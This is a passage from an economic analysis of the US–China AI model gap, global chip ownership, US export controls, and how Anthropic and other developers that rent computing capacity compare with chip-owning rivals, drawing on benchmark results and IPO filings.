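How many months Chinese models trail American ones depends on how the lag is measured. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, a score Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But the gap in points between Kimi K2.6 and the newest American models was about as large as OpenAI's improvement from August 2025 to April 2026. The index is also imprecise, and the margin of error for Kimi K2.6 included the estimates for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

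### Results from the second half of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it ranked ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's voting and cost 40% less. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 but Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

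A week later, British and American government testers at UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 "significantly below" the leading models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Its overall score was 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

How far Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trails its competitors depends heavily on the test. In October it scored 55 on the older version of Artificial Analysis' index, three points behind the leader. That month Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version, with 60% of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are private. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on it, 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Private questions may not explain the whole change, because the new version also replaced several tests,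 adding harder ones on programming and scientific research.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters were not yet public when the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 appeared. The best models already available to download, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32. 杨 (2026) points out in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that this was below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. But on a private programming test in the index, DeepSeek's model scored 28%, slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

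The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the gap in hacking ability by testing models on simulated computer networks. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi, a Chinese model from October, did about as well as Mythos, an Anthropic model from June, although neither completed the hardest network. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The new result suggests that the gap has stayed roughly the same since July.

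| Comparison | Type of test | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best American and Chinese models, March (Stanford HAI) | Public votes | 39 points, or about 56 votes in 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models, April (CAISI) | Nine benchmarks, two of them non-public | 8 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, from January (Epoch AI) | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5, October (Artificial Analysis) | Index of mostly private tests | 12 points |
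| Open-weight and closed models, July (AISI) | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |

On these results, Chinese developers have technical parity on public votes and some public tests, but are about four to eight months behind on harder or less familiar work. A lag of a few months matters more in hacking than in translating documents or answering customers, because an attacker may need a capability that defenders have not yet prepared for.

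### Two estimates of China's computing capacity

The gap in chips is much wider. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The five American hyperscalers, the companies with the largest fleets of data centres, owned more than 70%. Epoch's other figures imply a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, so Chinese companies owned about one million.

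A chart in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a RAND commentary by AI policy researcher Lennart Heim, puts American computing capacity at 77% of the total and China's at 12%. That is a ratio of 6.4 to one, though the commentary's text gives it as "roughly 10 times". Epoch's figures give China a smaller share, with the American hyperscalers alone owning about 14 times as much capacity as all Chinese companies.

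Part of the difference is timing. Heim wrote in April 2025, and Epoch found that China's share had fallen over time as American companies bought chips faster. Heim and Epoch also seem to have counted chips from Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, differently. Heim reported that Huawei had used a front company to obtain about three million dies, the pieces of silicon it assembles into chips, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. He counted them as about one million H100-equivalents, as much as Epoch's total for all Chinese owners eight months later. Epoch counted chips that customers had bought, so it would have left out dies still in storage.

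Epoch's figure also leaves out smuggled chips and the foreign computing capacity that Chinese companies rent. By one estimate, more than 100,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Each year of smuggling at that rate would add at most about a tenth to China's total. Rented capacity is harder to estimate and could be larger. But even if the two together doubled China's share to 10%, the American hyperscalers would still own about seven times as much.

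### One model and many copies

According to Heim, Chinese developers keep up because training one good model takes only a small part of a country's chips. He compares chips to production lines. A manufacturer with few lines can still make an excellent product, but it can't make many and has less room to experiment with new ones.

Epoch estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. In practice an H100 chip might perform about 400 trillion operations a second, so 2,000 of them could finish the training in 12 weeks. That is about 0.2% of the chips that Chinese companies owned. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as many operations, though it calls that estimate speculative. GPT-5 scored only two points higher than Kimi K2.5 on Epoch's index.

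The comparison somewhat overstates Moonshot's efficiency. Kimi K2.5 came out more than five months after GPT-5, when developers knew more about efficient training. The figure also leaves out failed experiments, which can use more computing time than the final run.

A simple division gives the number of copies a developer can run at the same time:

*copies = compute assigned to inference ÷ compute per copy*

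Suppose the United States has ten million H100-equivalents and China has one million, and each uses half for inference. Suppose also that the Chinese model is twice as efficient, so each copy needs a tenth of an H100, while each copy of the American model needs a fifth.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for inference (H100-equivalents) | 5,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Compute per copy | 0.2 | 0.1 |
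| Copies | 25,000,000 | 5,000,000 |

The United States has ten times as much compute as China but runs only five times as many copies of its AI models. If the compute ratio were 6.4 to one, as in Heim's chart, the US lead in copies would be about three to one, and with Epoch's ratio of 14 to one, it would be seven to one. China could double its copies by using all its chips for inference, but it would then have none left to train the next model.

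China's efficiency advantage may be smaller than two to one. CAISI compared the cost of running DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Only the best result amounts to a twofold advantage, and prices are a rough guide to compute because they also include the seller's profit.

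Publishing a model's parameters can also cancel its efficiency advantage. If Kimi needs half as much compute as an American model of the same quality, American companies can download Kimi and run it on their larger fleets of chips. In the example, they could then run 50 million copies to China's 5 million, restoring the tenfold lead.

### Whether more copies bring more power

Heim imagines each copy of a model as a remote employee, so a country with ten times the compute can employ ten times as many. For separate jobs, such as answering customers, five times as many copies can do five times as much work, as long as there are enough customers.

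The advantage is smaller when many copies attempt the same problem. Suppose *n* copies are looking for a flaw in a program, their attempts are independent, and one success is enough. If each copy has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance for one copy | 5 copies | 25 copies | Advantage of 25 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | almost 100% | 1.03 times |
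| 10% | 41% | 93% | 2.3 times |
| 1% | 5% | 22% | 4.5 times |

Extra copies help most with hard problems. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts aren't independent and the actual advantage is smaller than the one shown in the table. If the model can't solve a problem at all, adding copies won't help. In hacking, where Kimi K3 did much worse than the American models, the quality of each copy may therefore matter more than the number.

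Many projects also have to wait for things that more copies cannot speed up, such as laboratory tests or a regulator's approval. No single person or institution directs a country's whole computing capacity. American chips belong to competing companies and serve customers around the world, so the national total overstates what the government could use in a conflict. The copies calculation reasonably estimates how much AI work each country could do, but a country's power may grow much more slowly than the amount of work.

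### Cheap models that others can run

Chinese developers have responded to their shortage of chips by trying to compete in a different way. According to DW, the German broadcaster, they have concentrated on open models that are "good enough" rather than on the most advanced ones. Moonshot also sells Kimi K3 at well below its American competitors' prices. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of the software organisation Mozilla, argued in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that American companies would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as a serious threat.

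Low prices mainly help buyers, as they did when Ash and Birch could rent cheap factories. But low prices could also weaken American developers, which need high revenue to pay for more chips. A Chinese company or government might accept small profits to achieve this.

Releasing a model openly lets other people supply the hardware. A hospital in Brazil or a government in Africa can run Moonshot's model on its own or rented machines, so Moonshot needs no extra chips to serve it. Neither Moonshot nor the US government can later take the model away, which gives users some independence from both countries. Open release can also spread Chinese technology much further than Chinese data centres could.

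When a developer gives away a model, the owner of the hardware that runs it gets most of the money. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory even if each took only half a byte, so a user would need at least 18 H100s just to load it. Most customers would have to rent these machines, and American hyperscalers own most of the world's supply. In Teece's terms, Moonshot gives away an innovation that is easy to copy, while other companies own the scarce complement, the hardware. Google also gave Android away, but it had advertising income to pay for it.

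### Electricity, factories and robots

China has large amounts of other complementary assets. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and does nearly 30% of the world's manufacturing. In 2024 its factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots, more than half the world total, compared with about 34,000 in the United States.

Plentiful electricity partly makes up for weaker chips. Heim estimated that matching a cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's best chips, which would use more energy and be harder to coordinate. A country with spare power can supply the extra energy. But electricity cannot replace missing chips, so it gives China only a limited advantage while chips are in short supply. If Chinese manufacturers learned to make good chips in large numbers, China's power supply would become much more valuable.

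Factories and robots will matter most when AI can do physical work reliably. Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, though they do far better in controlled settings. Driverless taxis are further along, and neither China nor the United States is clearly ahead in them. China's Apollo Go completed 11 million fully driverless rides in 2025, an average of about 210,000 a week, while the American company Waymo reached about 450,000 trips a week.

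Jeffrey Ding, who distinguishes inventing a technology from spreading it through an economy, doubts that China will adopt AI as widely as the quality of its best laboratories suggests. He notes that Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt earlier digital technologies, such as cloud computing. China has bought robots quickly, which is evidence against a general claim that it adopts technology slowly. But a large manufacturer can install thousands of robots without much effect on how small firms, hospitals or local governments use software.

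Ding developed this argument before cheap open-weight models became common. These models make good software less expensive to adopt, but firms still need usable records and staff who know how to use them. If Ding is right, China could have enough chips to run all the copies of the models its businesses want and still gain less from AI than the United States. The chip shortage will matter more if he is wrong, because businesses will want more copies than China can run.

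### Chip controls

The United States blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China in 2018 and of advanced AI chips in 2022. Heim describes these controls as valuable but leaky. Nvidia slightly modified its chips to stay within the 2022 limits, and Heim credits these versions with enabling DeepSeek's rise. After word of a coming restriction leaked, Chinese companies also stockpiled the special memory that AI chips need.

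In January 2026 the American government stopped presumptively refusing exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began considering them case by case, under strict conditions, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia's advanced chips in other countries instead of importing them.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. The US Commerce Department's export-control agency said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing controls through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing capacity to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in the government's unit of chip performance, which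 works out at about 760 H100s. The limit covers data centres that work together as one. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

With 760 H100s, a developer would need more than seven months to train a model like Kimi K2.5, compared with 12 weeks with 2,000. Larger models such as Kimi K3 would probably take much longer. The limit therefore lets a Chinese company rent enough chips to run a small service or an experiment, but hardly enough to train a new leading model.

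Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computing capacity it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers, according to Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (2026). It usually releases a major model every six months. The company expects that interval to grow to 12 months or longer if it loses all its foreign capacity, according to people familiar with the company cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

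If each major Kimi model matched a four-month-old American model at release, and American models improved steadily, Moonshot's average lag would depend on how often it released major models. With one every six months, the lag would range from four to ten months and average seven. With one every 12 months, it would range from four to 16 months and average ten. Smaller updates like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which appeared about three months after Kimi K3, would reduce the average.

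This qualifies Heim's distinction between making one good model and running many copies. A country with few chips can train a good model, but its companies still need enough chips to train the next one on time, and leading models keep getting larger. Heim anticipated this when he wrote that export controls might eventually "bite harder" if the trend towards larger clusters continued.

Chips are only one cause of delay. Z.ai had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed American companies' better defences against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. If Chinese developers have relied heavily on distillation, their near-parity depended partly on access to the American models they were trying to match. Z.ai instead released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and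 says that a new design lets the model match others about three or four times its size.

The forecasts for Moonshot and Z.ai come from unnamed people and appeared a week after the rule took effect. Data centres that already provide significant capacity to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so the rule may not fully affect Moonshot before then.

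## American AI developers that rent computing capacity and those that own it

Export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese developers can buy or rent. American developers face no such limit, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which make two of the best models, own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies, some of which make competing models. Teece's theory suggests that the owners of such a scarce asset could take most of the profit from AI or keep the renters out of the business.

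### A forecast based on complementary assets

In *Old Moats for New Models* (working paper 2024, final version 2025), Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj applied Teece's theory to the companies that build large AI models. They expected patents to be of little use. Google researchers had described the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in a publicly available paper. Much AI research may also be unpatentable because it counts as an abstract idea.

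Azoulay and colleagues found that secrecy and know-how protect the leading developers fairly well from imitation. A developer can withhold a model's parameters and training data. Preparing the data and choosing the settings for a training run also take a lot of trial and error that textbooks don't cover. Azoulay and colleagues compare this with the early years of genetic engineering, when anyone could read the science but newcomers had to learn the techniques by working alongside the pioneers.

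Secrecy is unlikely to hold for long, because engineers change jobs and models leak. In March 2023, a week after Meta began taking researchers' requests for access to its Llama model, somebody posted the parameters on the forum 4chan. By the end of that year, start-ups and universities had based 30% of their new language models on Llama or its direct descendants. Customers still adopted the private models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

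Azoulay and colleagues therefore expected lasting protection to come from complementary assets, and listed six:

1. Chips for training, with the software and networks that make them work together.
2. The capacity and systems to run the finished model for its users.
3. Safety and governance procedures, which regulators may come to require.
4. Benchmarks for measuring what a model can do.
5. Large amounts of training data that are not public.
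6. Feedback from users, which can improve a model and so attract more users.

They predicted that a few large companies would control enough of these to confine newcomers to building applications, such as a legal assistant that runs on somebody else's model. Apple and Google had done much the same with smartphones. To prevent this in AI, they proposed that governments help universities and small firms share computing capacity. They also thought that Meta might weaken the large companies' control by giving its models away, and Chinese developers have since done much of what they hoped Meta would do.

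The economist Joshua Gans, who had written a book about how complementary assets protect established firms, replied that these might be the wrong six. In the 1990s, he and many regulators expected telecoms companies to win the internet economy because they owned the lines into people's homes. The main winner was Google, which did not exist when that debate began. Gans argues that Google won by solving the internet's biggest problem, the difficulty of finding anything on it. He expects the winner in AI to be whoever solves AI's biggest problem, though he says he doesn't know what that problem is.

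The telecoms example is weaker than it looks because, by Gans's own account, the campaign to regulate those companies largely succeeded. Regulation may therefore be why they could not make Google pay to reach its users. His forecast also cannot be tested until somebody identifies the problem. But he is right that an asset can be necessary to an industry without giving its owner control, as IBM found when its brand no longer persuaded customers to buy its computers.

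### Competition among developers

In their May 2026 essay *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that the maker of the best model will not collect most of the value. Their first thesis is that competition will keep models cheap, because a business can switch suppliers by changing a software setting. AI models lack the network effects that keep people on Facebook. Open-weight models also limit what anyone can charge. At the time of the essay, the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 cost $1.15 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25.

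Garicano and Saa-Requejo's second thesis is that the developers' suppliers are much harder to replace. They cite a forecast that AI chips will take 90% of the output of TSMC's N3 production process in 2027, up from 9% in 2025. Nvidia and the hyperscalers have already reserved capacity for years ahead, which a newcomer could not quickly match. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think that TSMC and Nvidia could charge far more but hold prices down to help the market grow.

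Thirdly, Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that most organisations are not short of intelligence. A tax authority could already use AI to find suspicious returns, but officials would still have to justify every decision in law and defend it on appeal. From 2009 the United States spent $27 billion on digitising hospital records, and more than a decade later doctors were spending about half their day filling them in. Garicano and Saa-Requejo therefore expect much of the value to go to organisations that manage to rearrange their work around AI.

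Developers that rent computing capacity have been compared to EMI, which reportedly needed rescuing by 1980 because it had spent all its CT scanner revenue on staying ahead. AI developers are under similar pressure, since the cost of training a leading model has grown by a factor of about 2.4 each year. But research spending was only one of EMI's troubles. The comparison fits the competitors better, since GE had income from other businesses, as Google and Meta have from advertising.

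### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. These figures count rented chips as belonging to the cloud companies that rent them out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead estimates how much capacity each of five American developers used across research, training and inference. The table shows its estimates for December 2025 in H100-equivalents, with the range that Epoch considers 90% likely to contain the true figure.

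| Developer | Best estimate | Likely range | Where it got the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's own |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly Meta's own |
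| SpaceX's AI arm, formerly xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

The OpenAI figure is the most reliable of the first four because OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres can draw. The ranges are too wide to tell whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more computing capacity, though Anthropic almost certainly had less than OpenAI. OpenAI owned hardly any chips, yet it was using about as much capacity as Google DeepMind, which belongs to the world's largest owner of AI chips.

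OpenAI, whose reach of about a billion users is itself a complementary asset, planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending has been growing faster, about fourfold a year compared with OpenAI's threefold. The same page puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. This revenue gap is far wider than the gap between the Chinese and American firms' models.

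### What Anthropic's accounts show

In October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and in November it added its third-quarter results to the filing. The table combines figures from two Fortune reports, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), with the quarter's computing bill from a newsletter, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

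| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Cost of computing and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Computing cost per dollar of revenue | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic blamed its $567 million third-quarter operating loss mainly on computing capacity rented at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under its long contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts spending on this short-notice capacity at about $5 billion, or roughly half the quarter's computing bill. The loss also includes $2 billion for matching employees' charitable donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit. The fall in the adjusted margin is better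 evidence that computing had become more expensive, because that margin excludes the donations and share-based pay.

Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing in the first half of 2025 and 55% of a much larger revenue a year later, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). Revenue had grown faster than the cost of the capacity Anthropic had reserved in advance. Once that capacity ran short, Anthropic had to pay the current price for the chips needed for each further sale, and chip owners began to take a larger share.

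These results support Garicano and Saa-Requejo's second thesis better than their first. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the two quarters, a small amount compared with sales of $17 billion. Customers were also buying Claude Opus 4.6 at about 22 times the price of MiniMax's model, which is hard to explain if they could switch easily and lose little. Anthropic's margin fell largely because of the cost of computing, as one would expect if its suppliers held the power.

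Anthropic had been cautious about reserving computing capacity. In December 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some competitors were taking reckless risks with their spending. Kim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Amodei had underestimated demand and that this would probably hurt Anthropic. Anthropic did pay more for the capacity it obtained at short notice.

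Immunex made a similar mistake with Enbrel and lost its lead because it could not quickly rent a drug plant. Anthropic was able to rent chips quickly, so although the shortage reduced its profit, its sales still grew by 47% in three months. Sales had grown by 144% in the previous quarter, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mostly to stronger competition from OpenAI and to Claude models that people disliked.

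Unlike EMI, Anthropic could also afford a bad quarter. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors can exchange for shares.

### Three companies that own their chips

Google comes closest to having all the complementary assets. At the end of 2025 it owned computing capacity equivalent to about five million H100 chips, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It designs its own AI chips, TPUs, and the chip company Broadcom helps manufacture them. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to about two million H100s, more than OpenAI's entire capacity nine months earlier.

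Google's AI laboratory used only about a third of the AI computing capacity Google owned at the end of 2025. About half went to the company's cloud business, which serves outside customers, including businesses that use Google's Gemini models. Much of the rest supported search, advertising and other products. Owning more chips than any other company has kept Google among the developers of leading models but has not put it clearly ahead. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI first and second.

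Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI rented. In mid-2025 it used perhaps half of its capacity to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Late that year its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made advanced AI the priority. He offered researchers very high pay and promised them as much computing capacity as anyone in the industry. Meta also began renting from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. In May 2026 Epoch still described it as trying to catch up, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo named Meta and xAI as companies that struggled to keep up despite almost unlimited resources.

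Meta is the most useful comparison with Anthropic, because Epoch's estimates of the computing capacity that researchers at the two companies used at the end of 2025 are close, with heavily overlapping ranges. A shortage of chips is therefore unlikely to be the main reason Meta's models were worse. A lack of the craft knowledge that Azoulay and colleagues describe is a more plausible reason, and Zuckerberg's offers suggest that he thought so too. However, models take months to develop, so Meta's results in early 2026 may still reflect the years when it put advertising first.

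The AI company xAI, which Elon Musk's SpaceX has since acquired, built its own data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. In March 2026 its best model was still close to the leaders in public voting. That spring it agreed to let Anthropic use all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of what xAI had been using at the end of 2025. xAI was also expanding Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, so it had not given up on its own models. SpaceX now rents capacity to Google as well.

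xAI's record says less about ownership than Meta's does, because xAI had only about half as much capacity as Anthropic. It may have fallen behind partly for lack of chips, in which case renting out so many of them was an odd way to catch up.

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If Anthropic were getting only Colossus 1, it would be paying $50,000 a year for each H100-equivalent. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, when its capacity averaged roughly a million H100-equivalents, or about $16,000 each. The real difference is smaller because Anthropic also gets part of Colossus 2, but Epoch also suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium.

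A company that uses its own chips gives up the rent it could have earned on them. Suppose a chip brings in $15,000 a year running its owner's model and would bring in $40,000 running another developer's better model. At a rent of $30,000, the owner gains $15,000 and the tenant $10,000. The owner should accept, even from a competitor, unless helping that competitor would cost it more than $15,000 in lost business. So a developer with a better model can rent chips that large owners would otherwise have used themselves.

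### Scarce and for rent

In the historical cases, good technology brought little power when a complement was scarce and nobody would share it on acceptable terms. Computing capacity in the United States has met only the first condition. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that hyperscalers would spend nearly $700 billion that year and still not meet demand. By May, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. But unlike the Soviet Union, which could not buy a semiconductor factory at any price, OpenAI and Anthropic could get chips by paying for them.

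AI developers that rent computing capacity are fairly safe from exclusion because they can choose among several suppliers, whereas the landlord in the example of Ash and Birch had no competitors. If Google refused to serve Anthropic, Amazon or Microsoft could take the business, so Google would lose the revenue without removing a competitor. But having several suppliers does not bring prices down while there is too little capacity to meet demand.

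Most AI chips can serve more than one tenant. Nvidia chips can run any developer's model, so a data centre full of them is specialised for AI but not for a particular company. If Anthropic left Colossus 1, SpaceX could look for another developer or use the chips itself. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are harder for a developer to switch away from, because engineers have to adapt their software to each type. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had Trainium chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s for Anthropic's use. Amazon would probably have trouble finding another customer for a site that large, and Anthropic would have trouble replacing it, so Project Rainier is close to a cospecialised asset.

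Azoulay and colleagues correctly predicted that a few companies would continue to make the leading models. Their forecast that the holders of complementary assets would confine newcomers to applications has been less accurate, since two companies that don't own large data centres make some of the best models and two that do have struggled. These cases are only a partial test of the forecast, because OpenAI and Anthropic were already leaders when it appeared. A company starting today would face the obstacles Azoulay and colleagues describe, including the craft knowledge that the leaders have built up since then.

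It would also need a huge amount of money. Capital is a generic asset, but very few companies can raise as much as AI now requires. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion, of which it still had $131 billion. Investors presumably provided so much because Anthropic already had good models and fast-growing sales. In this industry a good model has helped a company obtain its complements, roughly the reverse of what happened to EMI.

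### Long contracts and several suppliers

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion in the future, mostly on computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The table lists the largest agreements with cloud companies and SpaceX, using the terms that Sean and Forlini report.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
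| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 – July 2033 | It pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 – April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and does not put it right |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 – June 2033 | Only for a breach, or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 – 2029 | Either side could end the first agreement on 90 days' notice |

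SpaceX can end its agreement with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, according to the financial data company PitchBook (2026), which also points out that the two companies compete directly. A developer could hardly replace 300,000 H100-equivalents in that time during a shortage. But SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year by ending the agreement, and that prospect probably protects Anthropic better than the contract does.

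Under the three cloud agreements, by contrast, Anthropic will pay for data centres whether it uses them or not. This gives the cloud companies the kind of guarantee that Canon got from Apple, on a far larger scale, and lets them build knowing they will be paid. In return, Anthropic gets capacity for less than it would pay at short notice, and its suppliers cannot raise the price once it depends on them.

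Long contracts for computing capacity replace one risk with another, because the developer must keep making minimum payments even if its sales fall. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic cannot leave its suppliers, even though its own customers can leave at any time. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion within a year of September 2026, slightly more than its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Its cash and credit would cover about twice that amount, so the danger is a fall in sales in a later year.

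A contract also does not guarantee that the chips will arrive on time. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst warns that capacity under contract may still lack power, permits or a working connection. In October Microsoft told investors that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was running late. The analyst still thinks Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller developer, because it uses so many suppliers.

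Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' official filings and counted eighteen relationships with companies that supply it, invest in it or host its equipment. One of these is Anthropic's commitment of about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a company better known for delivering web pages quickly. OpenAI, which once relied mainly on Microsoft, also added Google as a supplier in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026.

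Having several suppliers is useful only if a developer can move its work between them. Anthropic spent years writing software that decides which jobs to run on which chips, and it can use chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. This makes each type of chip a little more generic for Anthropic. If Amazon raised its prices, Anthropic could shift some work to Google, up to the limit of Google's available capacity.

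### What the suppliers get in return

Besides collecting rent, the suppliers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all own shares in Anthropic, whose valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion just over a year later, according to Fortune (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Amazon has invested $18 billion and that Google has an option to buy another $10 billion worth of shares. Nobody can say exactly what these stakes are worth until the shares trade. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same set of notes differ by $15.7 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

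Owning a stake in a customer protects a supplier that also competes with it. If Claude takes customers from Gemini, Google loses Gemini sales but gains from renting computing capacity to Anthropic and from owning shares in it. Google therefore has less reason to cut Anthropic off or to worry about which of the two has the better model.

A cloud company that owns shares in Anthropic can profit from Anthropic's success but cannot control the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting stock whose holders are mainly "strategic business partners". The founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust elects most of the directors.

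Cloud companies also sell Anthropic's models to their business customers. Sales through their online marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, compared with 11% in 2023. Microsoft similarly runs OpenAI's models for its customers, and the two companies share the revenue. Access to these customers may make AI developers more dependent on the cloud companies than access to chips does. Anthropic can use its own software to move a computing job from one cloud to another, but it can't make a bank that has chosen to buy everything through Amazon switch providers.

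Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its suppliers have other kinds of leverage. In a shortage, they might "prioritize their own compute needs". They can also see how much capacity Anthropic orders and when, which could help them plan competing products. Neither risk shows up in a comparison of model quality, and both would matter most when a rival badly wanted to catch up.

### Chips of one's own

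Anthropic has begun a programme, Anthropic Direct, to depend less on competitors. Outside partners will find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment for its exclusive use. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Anthropic says this will replace the expensive capacity it now rents at short notice.

Anthropic's equipment financing arrangement provides a little less independence than its name suggests. According to Forlini, the partners in 2026 include Broadcom, with up to $42 billion in financing, Google, with $20 billion, and Amazon, with $15 billion. Google and Amazon would have less say over the day-to-day use of the equipment than they have in their own clouds, but Anthropic would still owe them money. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic planned to buy many TPUs, which Google designs, in 2026.

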